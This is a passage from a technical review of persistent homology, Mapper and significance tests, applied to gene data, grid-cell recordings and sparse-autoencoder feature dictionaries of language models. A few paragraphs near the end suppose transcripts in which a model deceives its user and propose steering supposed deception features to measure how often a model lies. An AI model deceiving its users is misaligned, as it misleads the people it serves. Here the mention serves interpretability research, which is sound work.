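H(i, j) is the average number of steps from i to j, and vol(G) is the sum of every point's edge count. If every edge were a one-ohm resistor, R would be the electrical resistance between i and j. In a large graph, R comes to depend only on how many edges i and j have, so the researchers use a corrected version that subtracts this part.

Diffusion distance starts one random walker at i and another at j and compares where they are likely to be after t steps. The corrected effective resistance sums the squares of these distances over all but the shortest times, so the user doesn't have to choose t. If distance is instead the length of the shortest path through the graph, a single stray edge across the circle creates a shortcut that can destroy the loop, whereas a random walker seldom takes that edge.

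Effective resistance and diffusion distance both detected the circle in 50 dimensions at noise levels where the ordinary distance failed. They also did better on two linked circles, a pinched circle and a sphere. On a torus, effective resistance only matched the ordinary distance and diffusion distance did badly, until the researchers sampled it more densely. No method falsely detected a persistent loop on the sphere.

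The next tests used six datasets of gene activity in single cells, with between 10 and 5,156 dimensions, where biologists already know of a cycle such as cell division. The two distances scored higher than their competitors on all six. The malaria data should contain two loops, one for the parasite's cycle in red blood cells and one for its passage between humans and mosquitoes. Persistent homology missed them with the usual correlation distance but found them with either of the two distances, scoring above 0.9.

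These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because Damrich and colleagues knew how many loops to expect and reported the best settings for each method on each dataset. They did find, however, that the two remedies were not very sensitive to their settings. Some methods gave long bars for loops that made no biological sense, and the researchers discovered this only by looking at the cells involved. They have no proof that the remedies work in general, and they leave the search for unknown loops to future work.

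### What distance concentration does to decoder vectors

The cosine similarity of two random vectors in 2,304 dimensions is 0 ± 0.021 (one standard deviation, 1/√2304). If the vectors have length 1, the distance between them is 1.414 ± 0.015. A dictionary of 16,000 such vectors has 128 million pairs, of which the closest would be about 1.33 apart and the farthest about 1.50. Every loop and void would be born and die between those two distances, so its death value could be at most about 1.13 times its birth value.

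Related features in a trained dictionary, unlike random vectors, can be much closer than 1.33. But most pairs are unrelated and roughly orthogonal, so a barcode of the whole decoder cloud should contain a similar cluster of short bars just below 1.414. A loop is evidence of structure only if it is born at a scale clearly below 1.33 (a cosine similarity of about 0.12), because random vectors also produce loops above that scale.

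The loop in the worked example passes this test easily, since it is born at 0.868. But if only half of each weekday vector's squared length lies in the plane of the circle, and the other half lies in a direction that no other feature shares, neighbouring days are 1.17 apart instead of 0.868. In the whole decoder cloud, unrelated features still close the loop at about 1.41. The ratio of death to birth is then 1.21, which is below Damrich and colleagues' cut-off of 1.25, so the loop would be discarded. If the analyst selects the seven weekdays first, the same loop lasts until 1.70 and passes.

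Spectral distances are hard to apply to dictionary features. A group of seven features is too small for a graph that links each feature to 15 neighbours, and the torus result suggests that the method needs dense sampling. In the full dictionary, the graph links every feature to k neighbours even if none are close, so an isolated feature's neighbours are nearly arbitrary. The method is better suited to the activation cloud, because an analyst can run the model on more text and collect activations from thousands of tokens. Damrich and colleagues call neural network activations a promising use but did not test any.

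### How Mapper's settings create and remove structure

Mapper avoids some of this trouble by using a lens, but the result then depends on which lens is chosen. Loughrey, Orr and colleagues (2020), in *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs*, searched gene activity data from 1,027 breast cancer patients for a hotspot, meaning a connected region of the graph where unusually many patients survived. Their hand-made graph used the standard deviation of each patient's values as its lens and had a hotspot of three patients. They then tried three kinds of random lens, 1,000 of each. Each kind gave at least one graph with a hotspot, and the reported hotspots contained 51, 21 and 49 patients, none of whom were among the original three.

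All three patients in the hand-made hotspot had tumours without oestrogen receptors, while 20 of the 21 in one of the new hotspots had tumours with them. Loughrey and colleagues regard the larger hotspots as an improvement and leave the problem of overfitting for later. But a search through 1,000 lenses for a region of high survival might well succeed on shuffled data too. The same problem would arise if an analyst tried lens after lens until the features labelled as deceptive gathered in one arm of the graph.

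Mapper's output also depends on the number of intervals. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* reports tests on a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, with a hole cut in it. With height as the lens, the correct graph has one loop. Mapper found one loop with 6 or 12 intervals, but 26 loops with 24 intervals and 28 loops with 28. The paper calls this a topological explosion. Narrow intervals split the sheet into many small clusters, whose overlaps form a mesh. Ball mapper is similarly sensitive to its radius. On a noisy circle, it found 63 loops at a radius of 0.1, one at 0.2 and 16 at 0.35.

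The framework's three axes are stability, cluster quality, and how well the graph preserves the shape of the data. The main finding is that they conflict. When the researchers resampled the Swiss roll 50 times, ball mapper's loop count varied least, by 8.8% compared with 14.9% for conventional Mapper, but ball mapper produced several hundred loops where the data has at most two. The most stable setting of conventional Mapper preserved neither the topology nor the shape. Standard scores for compact, well-separated clusters were also a poor guide, since breaking a continuous sheet into pieces can raise them.

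Combining many graphs into a consensus did not solve the problem either. On the Swiss roll, conventional Mapper broke into as many as nine components at high resolution, while the consensus graph stayed connected. But the consensus graph had about 27 loops instead of one, and on the noisy circle it had more than 40.

The test closest to a feature dictionary used 1,797 images of handwritten digits in 64 dimensions. Ball mapper produced one component with 11,054 loops, and conventional Mapper produced 12 components with one loop. Nobody knows the true topology of these images, but the two graphs cannot both represent it accurately. The review recommends ball mapper for "topology recovery on manifolds", which is hard to reconcile with its own results. Its advice to use ball mapper when no natural lens exists is more reasonable, as long as the user ignores the loops.

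### Choosing the settings by measurement

*A Numerical Measure of the Instability of Mapper-Type Algorithms* (Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to compare Mapper settings. Mapper gives each point a set of labels, one for every cluster that contains it. To compare two outputs, the method renames the clusters within each interval to make the outputs agree as well as possible, then takes the fraction of points whose label sets still differ. Instability is the expected value of this fraction for two independent samples from the same source.

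With only one dataset, the analyst can estimate it as follows:

1. Divide the points at random into k equal blocks.
2. Leave out one block at a time and run Mapper on the rest, which gives k outputs.
3. Compare every two outputs on the points they share, and average the results.

An instability of 0.05 means about one point in 20 changes its place in the graph. The researchers compute this number over a grid of settings and treat each local minimum as a candidate.

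They tried this on 5,000 noisy points from two concentric circles, with 17 intervals and 35% overlap, while varying the distance at which the clustering method links points. Instability peaked at a linking distance of just over 0.1, where the graph lost detail in the inner circle, at about 0.32, where that circle vanished, and at about 0.45, where the two circles began to merge. In a second experiment they varied the number of intervals and the overlap, and again the peaks mostly coincided with changes in the graph's structure.

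A graph between the peaks can be stable and still lack the inner circle. In the extreme case, one interval with one cluster gives a single node and an instability of zero. Belchí and colleagues therefore advise looking at the whole grid of settings and trusting extra structure when it appears without much extra instability. Their measure also holds the lens fixed, so it would not have shown Loughrey and colleagues that another lens selects different patients.

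Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017), in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, go further and derive settings from the data. They prove that the bottleneck distance between the Mapper graph and the true Reeb graph is at most

r + 2ω(δ)

Here r is the length of the intervals, δ is the distance at which the clustering step links points, and ω(δ) is the most the lens can change over a distance of δ. For a projection, such as a principal component, ω(δ) is at most δ. The bound holds if the points lie on a smooth, compact surface (of any dimension), every place on the surface is within δ/4 of a data point, δ is small compared with the scale at which the surface curves and folds, and the lens values of any two linked points differ by less than the overlap of two intervals.

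To choose δ, they take a random subsample and find the largest distance from any remaining point to its nearest neighbor in the subsample. They then make the intervals just long enough to meet the condition on the lens. With these settings and a smooth lens, the expected error shrinks roughly in proportion to (1/n)^(1/b), where n is the number of points and b is the dimension of the surface. No method can do much better in the worst case. Halving the error takes about four times as many points on a two-dimensional surface and about 1,000 times as many on a ten-dimensional one.

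The researchers also compute confidence regions for the loops and branches of the graph. The method they proved valid needs a great many points. Its regions were very large even with 10 million points from a Klein bottle (a closed surface) in four dimensions. In practice they use the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the data with replacement and checks how much the graph changes, though they have not proved that this is valid for Mapper. In a study of 145 people with and without diabetes, the bootstrap supported two branches at the 85% level, matching the two forms of the disease that earlier researchers had identified. On 72 photographs of a toy duck, similar to the cat photographs on which Dłotko tested ball mapper, Mapper found the loop, but the bootstrap could not rule out that it was an artifact.

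The decoder cloud does not meet the theorem's conditions. As with landmarks, if the subsample omits even one feature that has no close neighbours, δ is at least 1. The permitted error for a projection lens is then more than 2, but the lens only ranges from −1 to 1.

Newer variants of Mapper choose more of the settings automatically. *Homology-Preserving Dimensionality Reduction via Adaptive Mapper and Landmark Isomap* (Khourashahi, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2026) first computes a barcode, then uses narrower intervals wherever the barcode contains a significant loop. By default, a loop is significant if its bar is at least 35% as long as the longest one. The longest bar always qualifies, even in pure noise, so in high dimensions the method could refine the graph around a loop that does not exist.

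### Testing whether a bar is longer than chance

Significance tests are better developed for barcodes than for Mapper, according to *A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026), which proposes a test for groups that Mapper finds. In *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams*, Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (2014) treat the data as a random sample from an unknown shape and estimate how far the sample's barcode could be from the shape's. In their subsampling method, they draw many small subsamples, measure the Hausdorff distance from each to the full point cloud, find the value that only 5% of these distances exceed, and double it to get c. By the stability theorem, the true barcode is then within c of the observed one with about 95% probability. A bar longer than 2c counts as signal because an error of c at each end could not erase it.

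*An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) notes that confidence sets based on the stability theorem are often conservative. The subsampling method is useless for a decoder cloud. If the small subsamples omit even one isolated feature, c is at least 2 and a bar must be longer than 4 to pass. That is twice the largest possible distance between two points, so even a real loop would fail.

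Chazal, Fasy and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bootstrap for Persistence Diagrams and Landscapes*, apply the bootstrap to barcodes computed from an estimate of the data's density. They bootstrap the likely distance between the estimated and true densities, then use a version of the stability theorem to bound the error in the barcode. A later method, the bottleneck bootstrap, skips the theorem and instead recomputes the barcode for every resample to measure how far it moves. Carrière and colleagues noted that this method had been proved valid for barcodes computed from a density estimate, but not for barcodes computed from distances. Estimating a density in 2,304 dimensions from 16,000 features is not realistic.

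Resampling also treats each feature as one of many interchangeable draws. A resample of a large dictionary leaves out about 37% of the features, so it contains all seven weekdays only about 4% of the time. With one day missing, the widest gap in the circle is 1.564, but in the full decoder cloud unrelated features already fill in the circle at 1.414. The loop would therefore be missing from about 96% of resamples, even though it is real in the worked example.

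Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, take another approach, which is to describe what noise looks like. They measure a bar by the ratio of its death to its birth, π, instead of its length. The ratio does not change if all distances double. It also discounts loops that depend on an outlier, as *Beyond Signal and Noise* (2023) points out, because an outlier delays the birth. Their surprising claim is that, after rescaling, the ratios of noise loops follow the same distribution whatever process generated the points. For alpha complexes, which give the same barcode as Čech complexes, *Probing universal dynamics with topological data analysis in a gluonic plasma* (2023) gives the rescaling as

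ℓ = ½ log log π − 0.577 − ½ L̄

where L̄ is the average of log log π over all bars of the same dimension. For Vietoris–Rips complexes, the factor ½ becomes 1. The distribution is a left-skewed Gumbel distribution, under which a noise loop has a probability of exp(−e^ℓ) of scoring ℓ or more.

In the Vietoris–Rips case, this makes log π for noise loops follow an exponential distribution. A single loop is significant at the 5% level if its log π is at least about 5.3 times the typical value, defined as the geometric mean over all loops. Among 10,000 noise loops, about 500 would pass this test by chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of loops, a standard correction, raises the threshold to about 22 times the typical value. In a dictionary with 10,000 loops and a typical ratio of 1.01, the perfect weekday loop would pass, since its ratio of 1.63 gives a log π about 49 times the typical value.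 The version in which half of each vector is private would fail, since its ratio of 1.21 gives a log π about 19 times the typical value.

This test is practical because it needs only one barcode and no resampling, but it rests on a conjecture. In the later journal version, *A universal null-distribution for topological data analysis*, Bobrowski and Skraba base the conjecture on extensive experiments with simulated and real data. The conjectured law describes the limit of very large point clouds. A cloud of 16,000 nearly equidistant points in 2,304 dimensions is probably far from that limit, so it would be wise to check the test on random vectors first. *Multiple hypothesis testing with persistent homology* (2022) builds in such a check by simulating the noise distribution from a few summaries of the data and using it as a lookup table for p-values.

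### Features are not a random sample

Most of these guarantees assume that the points are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Features are not independent, because an SAE learns them together, and when one feature captures something, there is less need for another to capture it. They also don't come from one smooth surface, since a dictionary mixes thousands of unrelated concepts and may include dead features.

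Convergence theorems for growing samples also don't guarantee that barcodes will converge as dictionaries get larger. The theorems assume that the underlying shape stays fixed, so that more points give a better estimate of it. In a larger SAE, features split and new ones appear, which may change the shape itself.

The activation cloud of a selected group of features comes closer to meeting the assumptions. Its points are tokens, so more text gives more points while the dictionary stays fixed. Tokens from the same document are related, so an analyst should resample whole documents. Testing hundreds of groups also requires correcting for the number of groups, for the same reason as with the 10,000 loops.

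Even a very small p-value in either cloud rules out only the kind of noise the test assumes. If SAE training tends to arrange features in rings regardless of what the model has learned, those rings will pass every test in this section. Checking for this requires a different comparison, such as with a dictionary trained on a model with random weights.

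## Case studies from biology and neuroscience

Biologists and neuroscientists were the first users of Mapper and persistent homology, and they faced much the same problems as anyone mapping a feature dictionary. Their data had thousands of dimensions, no obvious way to measure distance, and no complete list of right answers to check against. Some of their findings have held up much better than others, mostly because of what the researchers did after they found a shape.

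### A group of breast tumours without deaths

The best-known result from Mapper dates from 2011, when Monica Nicolau, Arnold Levine and Gunnar Carlsson applied it to gene activity in 295 breast tumours. Carlsson is one of Mapper's inventors. Lang Fuentes, in *About the Mapper algorithm and its most famous application*, goes through their method step by step. They began by splitting each tumour's list of gene activities, T, into a part that resembles healthy tissue and a remainder, the disease component:

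T = Nc.T + Dc.T

From the disease component they kept the 262 genes that deviated significantly from healthy tissue. The distance between two tumours was the correlation distance, which compares the pattern across genes and ignores its overall strength. The lens measured how far a tumour was from healthy:

f(V) = (Σᵢ |gᵢ|ᵖ)^(k/p)

Here gᵢ is the value for gene i in the disease component. The team computed 50 versions of the lens, one for each combination of p from 1 to 5 and k from 1 to 10. The best-known graph uses p = 2 and k = 4, so its lens is the fourth power of the vector's Euclidean length. A tumour twice as far from healthy therefore gets 16 times the lens value. As a result, intervals of equal length separate the most abnormal tumours finely but group the near-normal ones together. Lang Fuentes remarks that the original paper leaves many such choices unexplained.

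Tumours similar to normal tissue were at one end of the graph. The other end split into two arms, one with low activity of the oestrogen receptor gene and one with high activity. *Cancer Genomics*, a textbook chapter, puts 22 tumours (7.5%) in a group on the second arm, named c-MYB+ after one of its highly active genes. None of the 22 patients died of the disease or developed metastases. Hierarchical clustering of the same data spread these tumours across several clusters.

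The finding is interesting because the researchers looked at survival only after they had drawn the graph. If they had used survival as the lens, the graph would have contained a group without deaths by construction. In this cohort 79 of the 295 patients died during follow-up, so 22 patients picked at random would all survive about once in 1,300 draws. That estimate doesn't account for differences in how long doctors followed each patient. It also somewhat overstates how unlikely the result was to arise by chance, because the team had 50 lenses and many possible groups to look at.

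Some of the other checks are close to circular. The team found genes whose activity differed between the c-MYB+ tumours and the rest of their arm of the graph, and two genes that separated the group from normal tissue without error. But Mapper had grouped these tumours because their gene activity was similar and far from normal, so an arbitrary set of neighbouring tumours at that end of the graph might well pass the same tests.

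*Cancer Genomics* also reports a check in a second cohort, 960 breast tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. The analysts selected the tumours in which two marker genes of the c-MYB+ group were more than twice as active as usual. The 32 patients (3.3%) with these tumours survived unusually well (p = 0.0112). This supports the two genes as markers, but the analysts did not build a new Mapper graph, so the check does not show whether the tumours would form their own group in the new data.

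Associations with survival are also surprisingly easy to find in breast cancer. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested whether gene sets unrelated to cancer predicted survival among the 295 patients of the Netherlands Cancer Institute cohort, which Nicolau's team had also used. A set from a study of laughter after meals did, as did more than 90% of random sets of over 100 genes and 26% of single genes. Of 47 published breast cancer signatures, 28 were not significantly better predictors than random sets of the same size. The main reason is that the activity of more than half of all genes rises or falls with how fast the cells are dividing, and fast-dividing tumours are more dangerous. When Venet and colleagues adjusted for this, nearly all of the associations disappeared. In another cohort,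 only 8% of single genes predicted survival by one count, not far above the 5% expected by chance, but 52% of a large collection of gene sets from all fields of biomedicine still did.

So a p-value of 0.0112 for two genes is weaker support than it looks. A better comparison would be with other groups of 22 tumours whose cells divide equally slowly. *Potential Tumor Suppressor Role for the c-Myb Oncogene in Luminal Breast Cancer* (2010) had also already ranked 147 tumours from the same institute by c-Myb activity alone, and reported that patients in the upper half lived longer. Mapper singled out a small group in which nobody died, which is a stronger pattern than the split on one gene, but the group could still be one end of a continuum rather than a distinct kind of tumour.

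### Diabetes subgroups and their rivals

In 2015 a team led by Li (not the Li of *The Geometry of Concepts*) looked for subgroups of type 2 diabetes. According to the review *Topological data analysis in biomedicine*, they used genotypes and clinical variables from electronic health records, and their Mapper graph showed three subgroups. Patients in the first tended to have kidney and retinal damage, both known complications of diabetes. Cancer and cardiovascular disease were typical of the second. The third was a mixture of cardiovascular disease, neurological disease, allergies and HIV. This mixture may have as much to do with who attends a hospital as with forms of diabetes.

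The team then searched for genetic markers specific to each subgroup and found some in genes whose functions matched the subgroup's illnesses. This genetic evidence is a better check on the subgroups than the list of illnesses, if the genotypes were not used to build the graph. Even then, a search through many markers will find some that differ between any three groups of people, so the markers need to be confirmed in other patients.

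Most later work on diabetes subgroups has used simpler methods and far fewer variables. The most influential example, by Ahlqvist and colleagues, used k-means, which divides points into k groups around k centres, with k chosen in advance. According to the summary in *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus*, the researchers obtained five groups from 8,980 Swedish patients, using measurements such as age at diagnosis, body mass index, long-term blood sugar, insulin production and insulin resistance. One of the five is not really a discovery, because a single antibody defines it, as *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features* explains. *Assessing reproducibility and utility of clustering of patients with type 2 diabetes* lists seven studies that found the division robust in other populations.

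Six standard measurements are easier to collect again elsewhere than a hospital's whole record system, which probably explains much of the difference in follow-up, more than any weakness in Mapper. *A novel diabetes typology* points out that the studies differ widely in which variables they use and how many. Different variables produce different groups. *Associations of diabetes subgroups and lifestyle with incident dementia* (2026) applied a self-organising map, a neural-network method, to 2,292 patients and found three subgroups. Two other methods gave the same number. One subgroup had high body weight and inflammation, one had late onset with high blood pressure and weak kidneys, and one had early onset with high blood sugar and cholesterol. These do not obviously correspond to the three subgroups of 2015, and agreement on the number of groups means little unless the groups also contain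 the same people, or the same kinds of people.

Groups can also be reproducible without being separate, because a method can divide a continuum in roughly the same places every time. *Etiologies underlying subtypes of long-standing type 2 diabetes* (2024) divided 348 Emirati patients into five clusters, four of which matched Ahlqvist's. But 197 of the patients (57%) fell where clusters overlap. Four of the five clusters had a negative average silhouette score, which means their members were on average closer to some other cluster than to their own.

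Such pieces may still be useful. In Dutch and Scottish cohorts of 3,054 and 6,145 people, *Trajectories of clinical characteristics, complications and treatment choices in data-driven subgroups* (2024) found that patients with severe insulin resistance had a 72% higher risk of a heart attack than those with mild diabetes and high HDL cholesterol, after adjusting for age. The study also compared the groups with the raw variables as predictors, which is a demanding test because a group label can only contain information that was already in the variables. The same test applies to a map of features, where the question is whether membership of a node predicts a feature's behaviour better than its decoder vector or nearest neighbour does.

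### The torus in grid-cell activity

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that help a rodent keep track of its location. Each cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the patterns of cells in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but are offset from one another. Because the patterns repeat, the whole module returns to its starting activity when a rat walks far enough in a straight line along one of the pattern's axes. This happens in two independent directions, so the module's possible states should form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

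Theorists had predicted this torus in grid cell activity long before anyone could record enough cells to test for it. In their continuous attractor network models, connections between the cells keep the joint activity on the torus regardless of sensory input. The models therefore also predict that the torus persists during sleep, unlike competing models in which the firing pattern comes from the cells' inputs.

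Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and identified six modules, with between 65 and 149 pure grid cells each. Every point in their point cloud is one moment, and its coordinates are the firing rates of all the cells in a module. They prepared the cloud as follows:

1. Smooth each cell's spikes over time, sample all cells every 50 milliseconds, and (for awake rats) drop the moments when the animal was nearly still.
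2. Keep the 15,000 moments with the most activity.
3. Standardise the firing rates and project the points onto the first six principal components.
4. Reduce the cloud to 1,200 points, favouring those in tightly knit neighbourhoods.
5. Replace the distances with ones based on neighbourhoods, and compute the barcode with Ripser.

For the last step, let dᵢⱼ be the cosine distance between point i and one of its 800 nearest neighbours, j. The new distance is −log mᵢⱼ, where

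m′ᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ / σᵢ)

mᵢⱼ = m′ᵢⱼ + m′ⱼᵢ − m′ᵢⱼ m′ⱼᵢ

Each point has its own scale σᵢ, set so that the point's strengths m′ᵢⱼ add up to log₂ 800, or about 9.6. This makes distances relative to how crowded the point's surroundings are. UMAP begins in the same way, and Damrich and colleagues later found that similar remedies work on noisy circles.

A torus has one component, two loops (one around the hole and one around the tube) and one void. For rats foraging in an open box, the barcodes of all six modules had exactly four long bars, one for each of these features. Gardner and colleagues compared them with 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, made by shifting each cell's spikes in time by a separate random amount. This preserves each cell's rhythm but destroys the coordination between cells. They then repeated all the preparation on each shuffle and computed a new barcode. Each of the four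 original bars was longer than every bar of the same dimension in the shuffled data. The researchers call this test a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not well established. Still, if dropping quiet moments or favouring dense neighbourhoods tended to create loops, the shuffled data would have had them too.

The torus stood out most clearly with six components, but choosing six for that reason alone would be circular. The later components also had little relation to the rat's position. Six has a theoretical basis too, since a hexagonal pattern is the sum of three waves and each wave takes two components, a sine and a cosine.

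Different shapes can have the same barcode. A sphere with two rings attached to it has one component, two loops and one void, like a torus. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the two loops to assign each moment two angles, which specify a position on the supposed torus. Most cells fired around a single position. In five of the six modules, the position on the torus predicted the cells' activity in the open box better than the rat's actual position did.

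They then moved the rats to a track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorts the hexagonal pattern of individual cells, but the torus remained. Cells stayed near their original positions on it, shifting by 31.5 degrees on average, compared with 135.8 degrees when the researchers shuffled which cell was which. The torus appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The researchers suggest that the module without a torus in either kind of sleep may have had too few cells, but it had 72, and another module with only 65 had a torus in both.

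The mix of cells seems a better explanation. In the module that lost its torus only in slow-wave sleep, Gardner and colleagues sorted the cells by spike timing, and the torus reappeared among the 69 cells that fire in bursts. Sorting cells after a failed analysis would normally be suspect, but this sorting did not use the torus, and bursting cells were also the most sharply tuned to position on the torus in all the other modules.

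Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) found the torus in mice, using two recording techniques, while the animals ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. However, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, analysed real recordings and a simple model and concluded that rhythmic activity plays a key role in making the torus appear. A torus in the barcode may therefore not come from the cells' wiring alone.

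### Brain scans without a known answer

Saggar, Sporns and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a new approach to reveal dynamical organization of the brain*, applied Mapper to brain imaging data. Each data point is again one moment, described by activity across the whole brain, and the graph is meant to show how the brain moves between states. Nobody knows what the correct graph looks like, and there is nothing like the hexagonal pattern of grid cells to check it against.

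In *NeuMapper*, Geniesse, Chowdhury and Saggar (2022) say that the first applications lacked a biologically grounded way to search the very large number of possible settings. In *Deconstructing the Mapper algorithm to extract richer topological and temporal features*, Haşegan, Geniesse, Saggar and colleagues (2024) add that the settings strongly affect the results, and that there is no gold standard for when a brain has really changed state. They therefore made synthetic data with known transitions and tested which settings recovered them before turning to real scans.

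This control would suit feature dictionaries well. A researcher could plant a family of related concepts in a toy model, train an SAE on it, and check which Mapper settings group the family's features together. Settings that work on the toy model may not work on Gemma-2-2b, but there is little reason to use settings that fail on the toy model.

### Mapper on the columns of a table

In all four cases, each point is a patient or a moment in time. These are the rows of the data table, and the columns are genes, clinical variables or neurons. For a language model, the rows are tokens or documents and the columns are features. The torus is therefore a precedent for studying the activation cloud, whose points are also rows. A map of the dictionary itself has features as its points, so its closest precedent is Mapper applied to columns.

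One can describe each gene by its list of values across patients, instead of each patient by a list of genes, so that two genes are close if they are active in the same people. *Cancer Genomics* calls this the "dual or transpose problem" and considers it probably the more interesting one for biologists, because genes that change together in a group of patients can reveal a shared mechanism. The chapter describes an early version that used persistent homology. Researchers clustered genes from 202 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and picked out 30 genes that characterised the two clusters that persisted longest. They used only dimension 0, which is equivalent to single-linkage clustering.

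Once the graph of genes exists, an analyst can colour it by a group of patients S. Each node v is a set of genes, and its colour is their average value over the group:

c_S(v) = (1/|v|) Σ_{i in v} (1/|S|) Σ_{t in S} xₜᵢ

Here xₜᵢ is the value of gene i in patient t. Colouring the same graph once for each group of patients shows where the groups differ. In a graph of about 1,500 genes from the Dutch breast tumours, one large region has nearly opposite colours for the c-MYB+ tumours and the basal-like tumours (a type with a poor outlook). In a graph of gut bacterial groups, the colours for patients with ulcerative colitis or Crohn's disease differ from those for healthy people in a few regions.

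The colitis example is more informative than the breast tumour example. The breast tumour types are derived from the same gene activities that colour the graph, so a strong contrast between them is guaranteed. Doctors do not diagnose colitis by counting bacteria, so the contrast in that example might not have appeared.

These pictures look convincing partly because neighbouring nodes have similar colours, but that is true of any group of rows. If dᵢⱼ is the ordinary distance between columns i and j, their averages over S can differ by at most

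dᵢⱼ / √|S|

If two genes have a correlation of 0.99 and each is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their averages over any half of the patients differ by at most 0.2. Coherent patches of red and blue will therefore appear even if S is a random half of the patients. To learn something from the colours, an analyst has to compare the contrast between two groups with the contrast after shuffling the group labels.

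For an SAE, xₜᵢ becomes fᵢ(xₜ), the activation of feature i on token t, and the graph is a Mapper graph of the co-activation cloud. An analyst could colour the graph once using transcripts in which a model deceived its user and once using honest transcripts. Averaging within nodes can hide the difference, though. Suppose a node contains feature A from the earlier example, which is active on lies told by characters in novels, and feature C, which is active on the punctuation of dialogue. A is active in 40 of 50 scenes with a lie and 5 of 50 honest scenes, while C is active in all 100. If an active feature counts as 1 and an inactive one as 0, the node's colour value is 0.90 for the lies and 0.55 for the honest scenes. The difference of 0.35 is half the difference for A alone, and if the node contained A and ten irrelevant features like C, it would be about 0.06.

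Sample size is easier to increase for feature dictionaries than for gene data. The breast cancer data cover about 22,000 potential genes but only 295 patients, so some genes will be close, or will differ between groups, by chance. A researcher with an SAE can get more samples by running more text through the model. Rare features can still have too few samples, and a feature for a particular kind of deception may well be rare.

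### Checks that carry over to feature dictionaries

The grid-cell torus is by far the most credible of these findings because theory had specified the shape in advance, the shuffled data went through every step of the analysis, and the same cells kept their positions in new conditions. These reasons matter more than how clean its barcodes are. The breast cancer group had only one strong check, an outcome that was not used to build the graph. *Cancer Genomics* describes another study, of 512 low-grade gliomas, in which the same kind of check worked better. The graph was built from gene activity alone, but its three groups had different mutations and matched an existing clinical classification.

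Automatic explanations are a weak outcome measure for a feature dictionary, even though a graph of decoder vectors does not use them. They describe the text on which a feature is active, and features with similar decoder vectors tend to be active on related text anyway. A feature's effect on the model's behaviour is closer to survival as an outcome. For example, a researcher could turn up each feature in a supposed deception region and measure how often the model lies. Venet and colleagues' results show why this test needs a random baseline. Strong steering with almost any feature may make a model's answers less accurate, so the region has to have a larger effect than random groups of features of the same size, steered at the same strength.

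Shuffled controls are easy to make for co-activation and activation clouds. Shifting each feature's activations along the text by a separate random amount, as Gardner and colleagues did with spikes, preserves how often the feature is active and in what bursts. This test is easy to pass, because features respond to topics and text within a document tends to share topics, so almost any real dictionary will look more organised than its shuffled version. The method can't be applied to decoder vectors, because they have no time axis to shift.

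A second cohort is far easier to obtain here than in medicine. The easiest way is to keep the dictionary, change the text, from novels to computer code, say, and check whether the same features remain neighbours in the co-activation cloud. This resembles moving the rats from the box to the track, while training a new dictionary is more like recording from a new animal. Most of the individual features may then have no close match, as in Shabalin and Piotrowski's paired transcoders, so a comparison would have to rest on the overall shape or on labelled families of features, as it did when researchers looked for a torus in mice.

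Prior predictions are the hardest to obtain. For the days of the week, the prediction is a single loop in calendar order, which the data could contradict in several ways. There is no comparable theory of whether features for deception or dangerous knowledge should form one component, several, or an arm of a larger graph, so an analyst is free to accept whichever appears.

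## Exploratory graphs of SAE and transcoder features

No existing theory predicts the shape of a whole feature dictionary, so researchers who draw Mapper-type graphs of one mostly describe what they see. The largest body of such work comes from BluelightAI, which sells Cobalt, the software that draws its graphs, and so has a commercial interest in the graphs looking useful. Gunnar Carlsson, who worked on the breast tumour study, has written the most posts on the company's research blog, *From the Lab*. The main academic example is the ball mapper tool that Yan and colleagues built for Gemma-2-2b.

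Neither group compared its graphs with a null model, redrew them from a retrained dictionary, or steered a set of features identified from a graph. Their findings are hypotheses to test, and some are much more promising than others.

### Relation words and a flare in GPT-2 small

BluelightAI's early graphs cover features from SAEs that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 small. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the company's method only as a variant of Mapper, so readers can't tell which choices produced a given node. The distances came from correlations between features across a body of text, so the features form a co-activation cloud. The post shows the graph's largest component, which comes from the densest region of the data.

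One part of the graph is a chain of three groups of features. The first responds to phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with", the second to verbs such as "connect" and "belong", and the third to phrases such as "according to" and "access to". BluelightAI sees a progression from conceptual relationships to more explicit and detailed ones, but the features may just be active around the preposition "to", an explanation that fits at least as well. All five verbs listed for the middle group are commonly followed by "to", and six of the eight phrases listed for the other two groups end in it. One of those phrases, "listening to", doesn't really describe a relationship.

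Another BluelightAI graph of GPT-2 small features has a long arm, or flare. The node farthest out contains features for social criticism, dissent and politics. A node further in has features for decisions and personal agency, followed by one with features for named people, companies and brands. BluelightAI describes this as a movement from abstract ideas to specific actors, but acknowledges that it picked out the features in each node that made sense together. The node with the named people also has many features for mathematics and programming, and the middle one has some for sports and video games.

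Both trends rest on only three nodes. Any three nodes placed in random order would still run from abstract to concrete, or the reverse, a third of the time. With three unrelated scales, the chance of a trend on at least one is about 70%. A longer path would be better evidence, since six nodes in random order would form a trend only once in 360. The real chance is higher than that, because nearby nodes contain similar features and so tend to change gradually on any scale. A fair test would have someone rate every feature for abstractness without seeing the graph, then compare the flare with other paths of the same length.

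### Features that depend on the previous token

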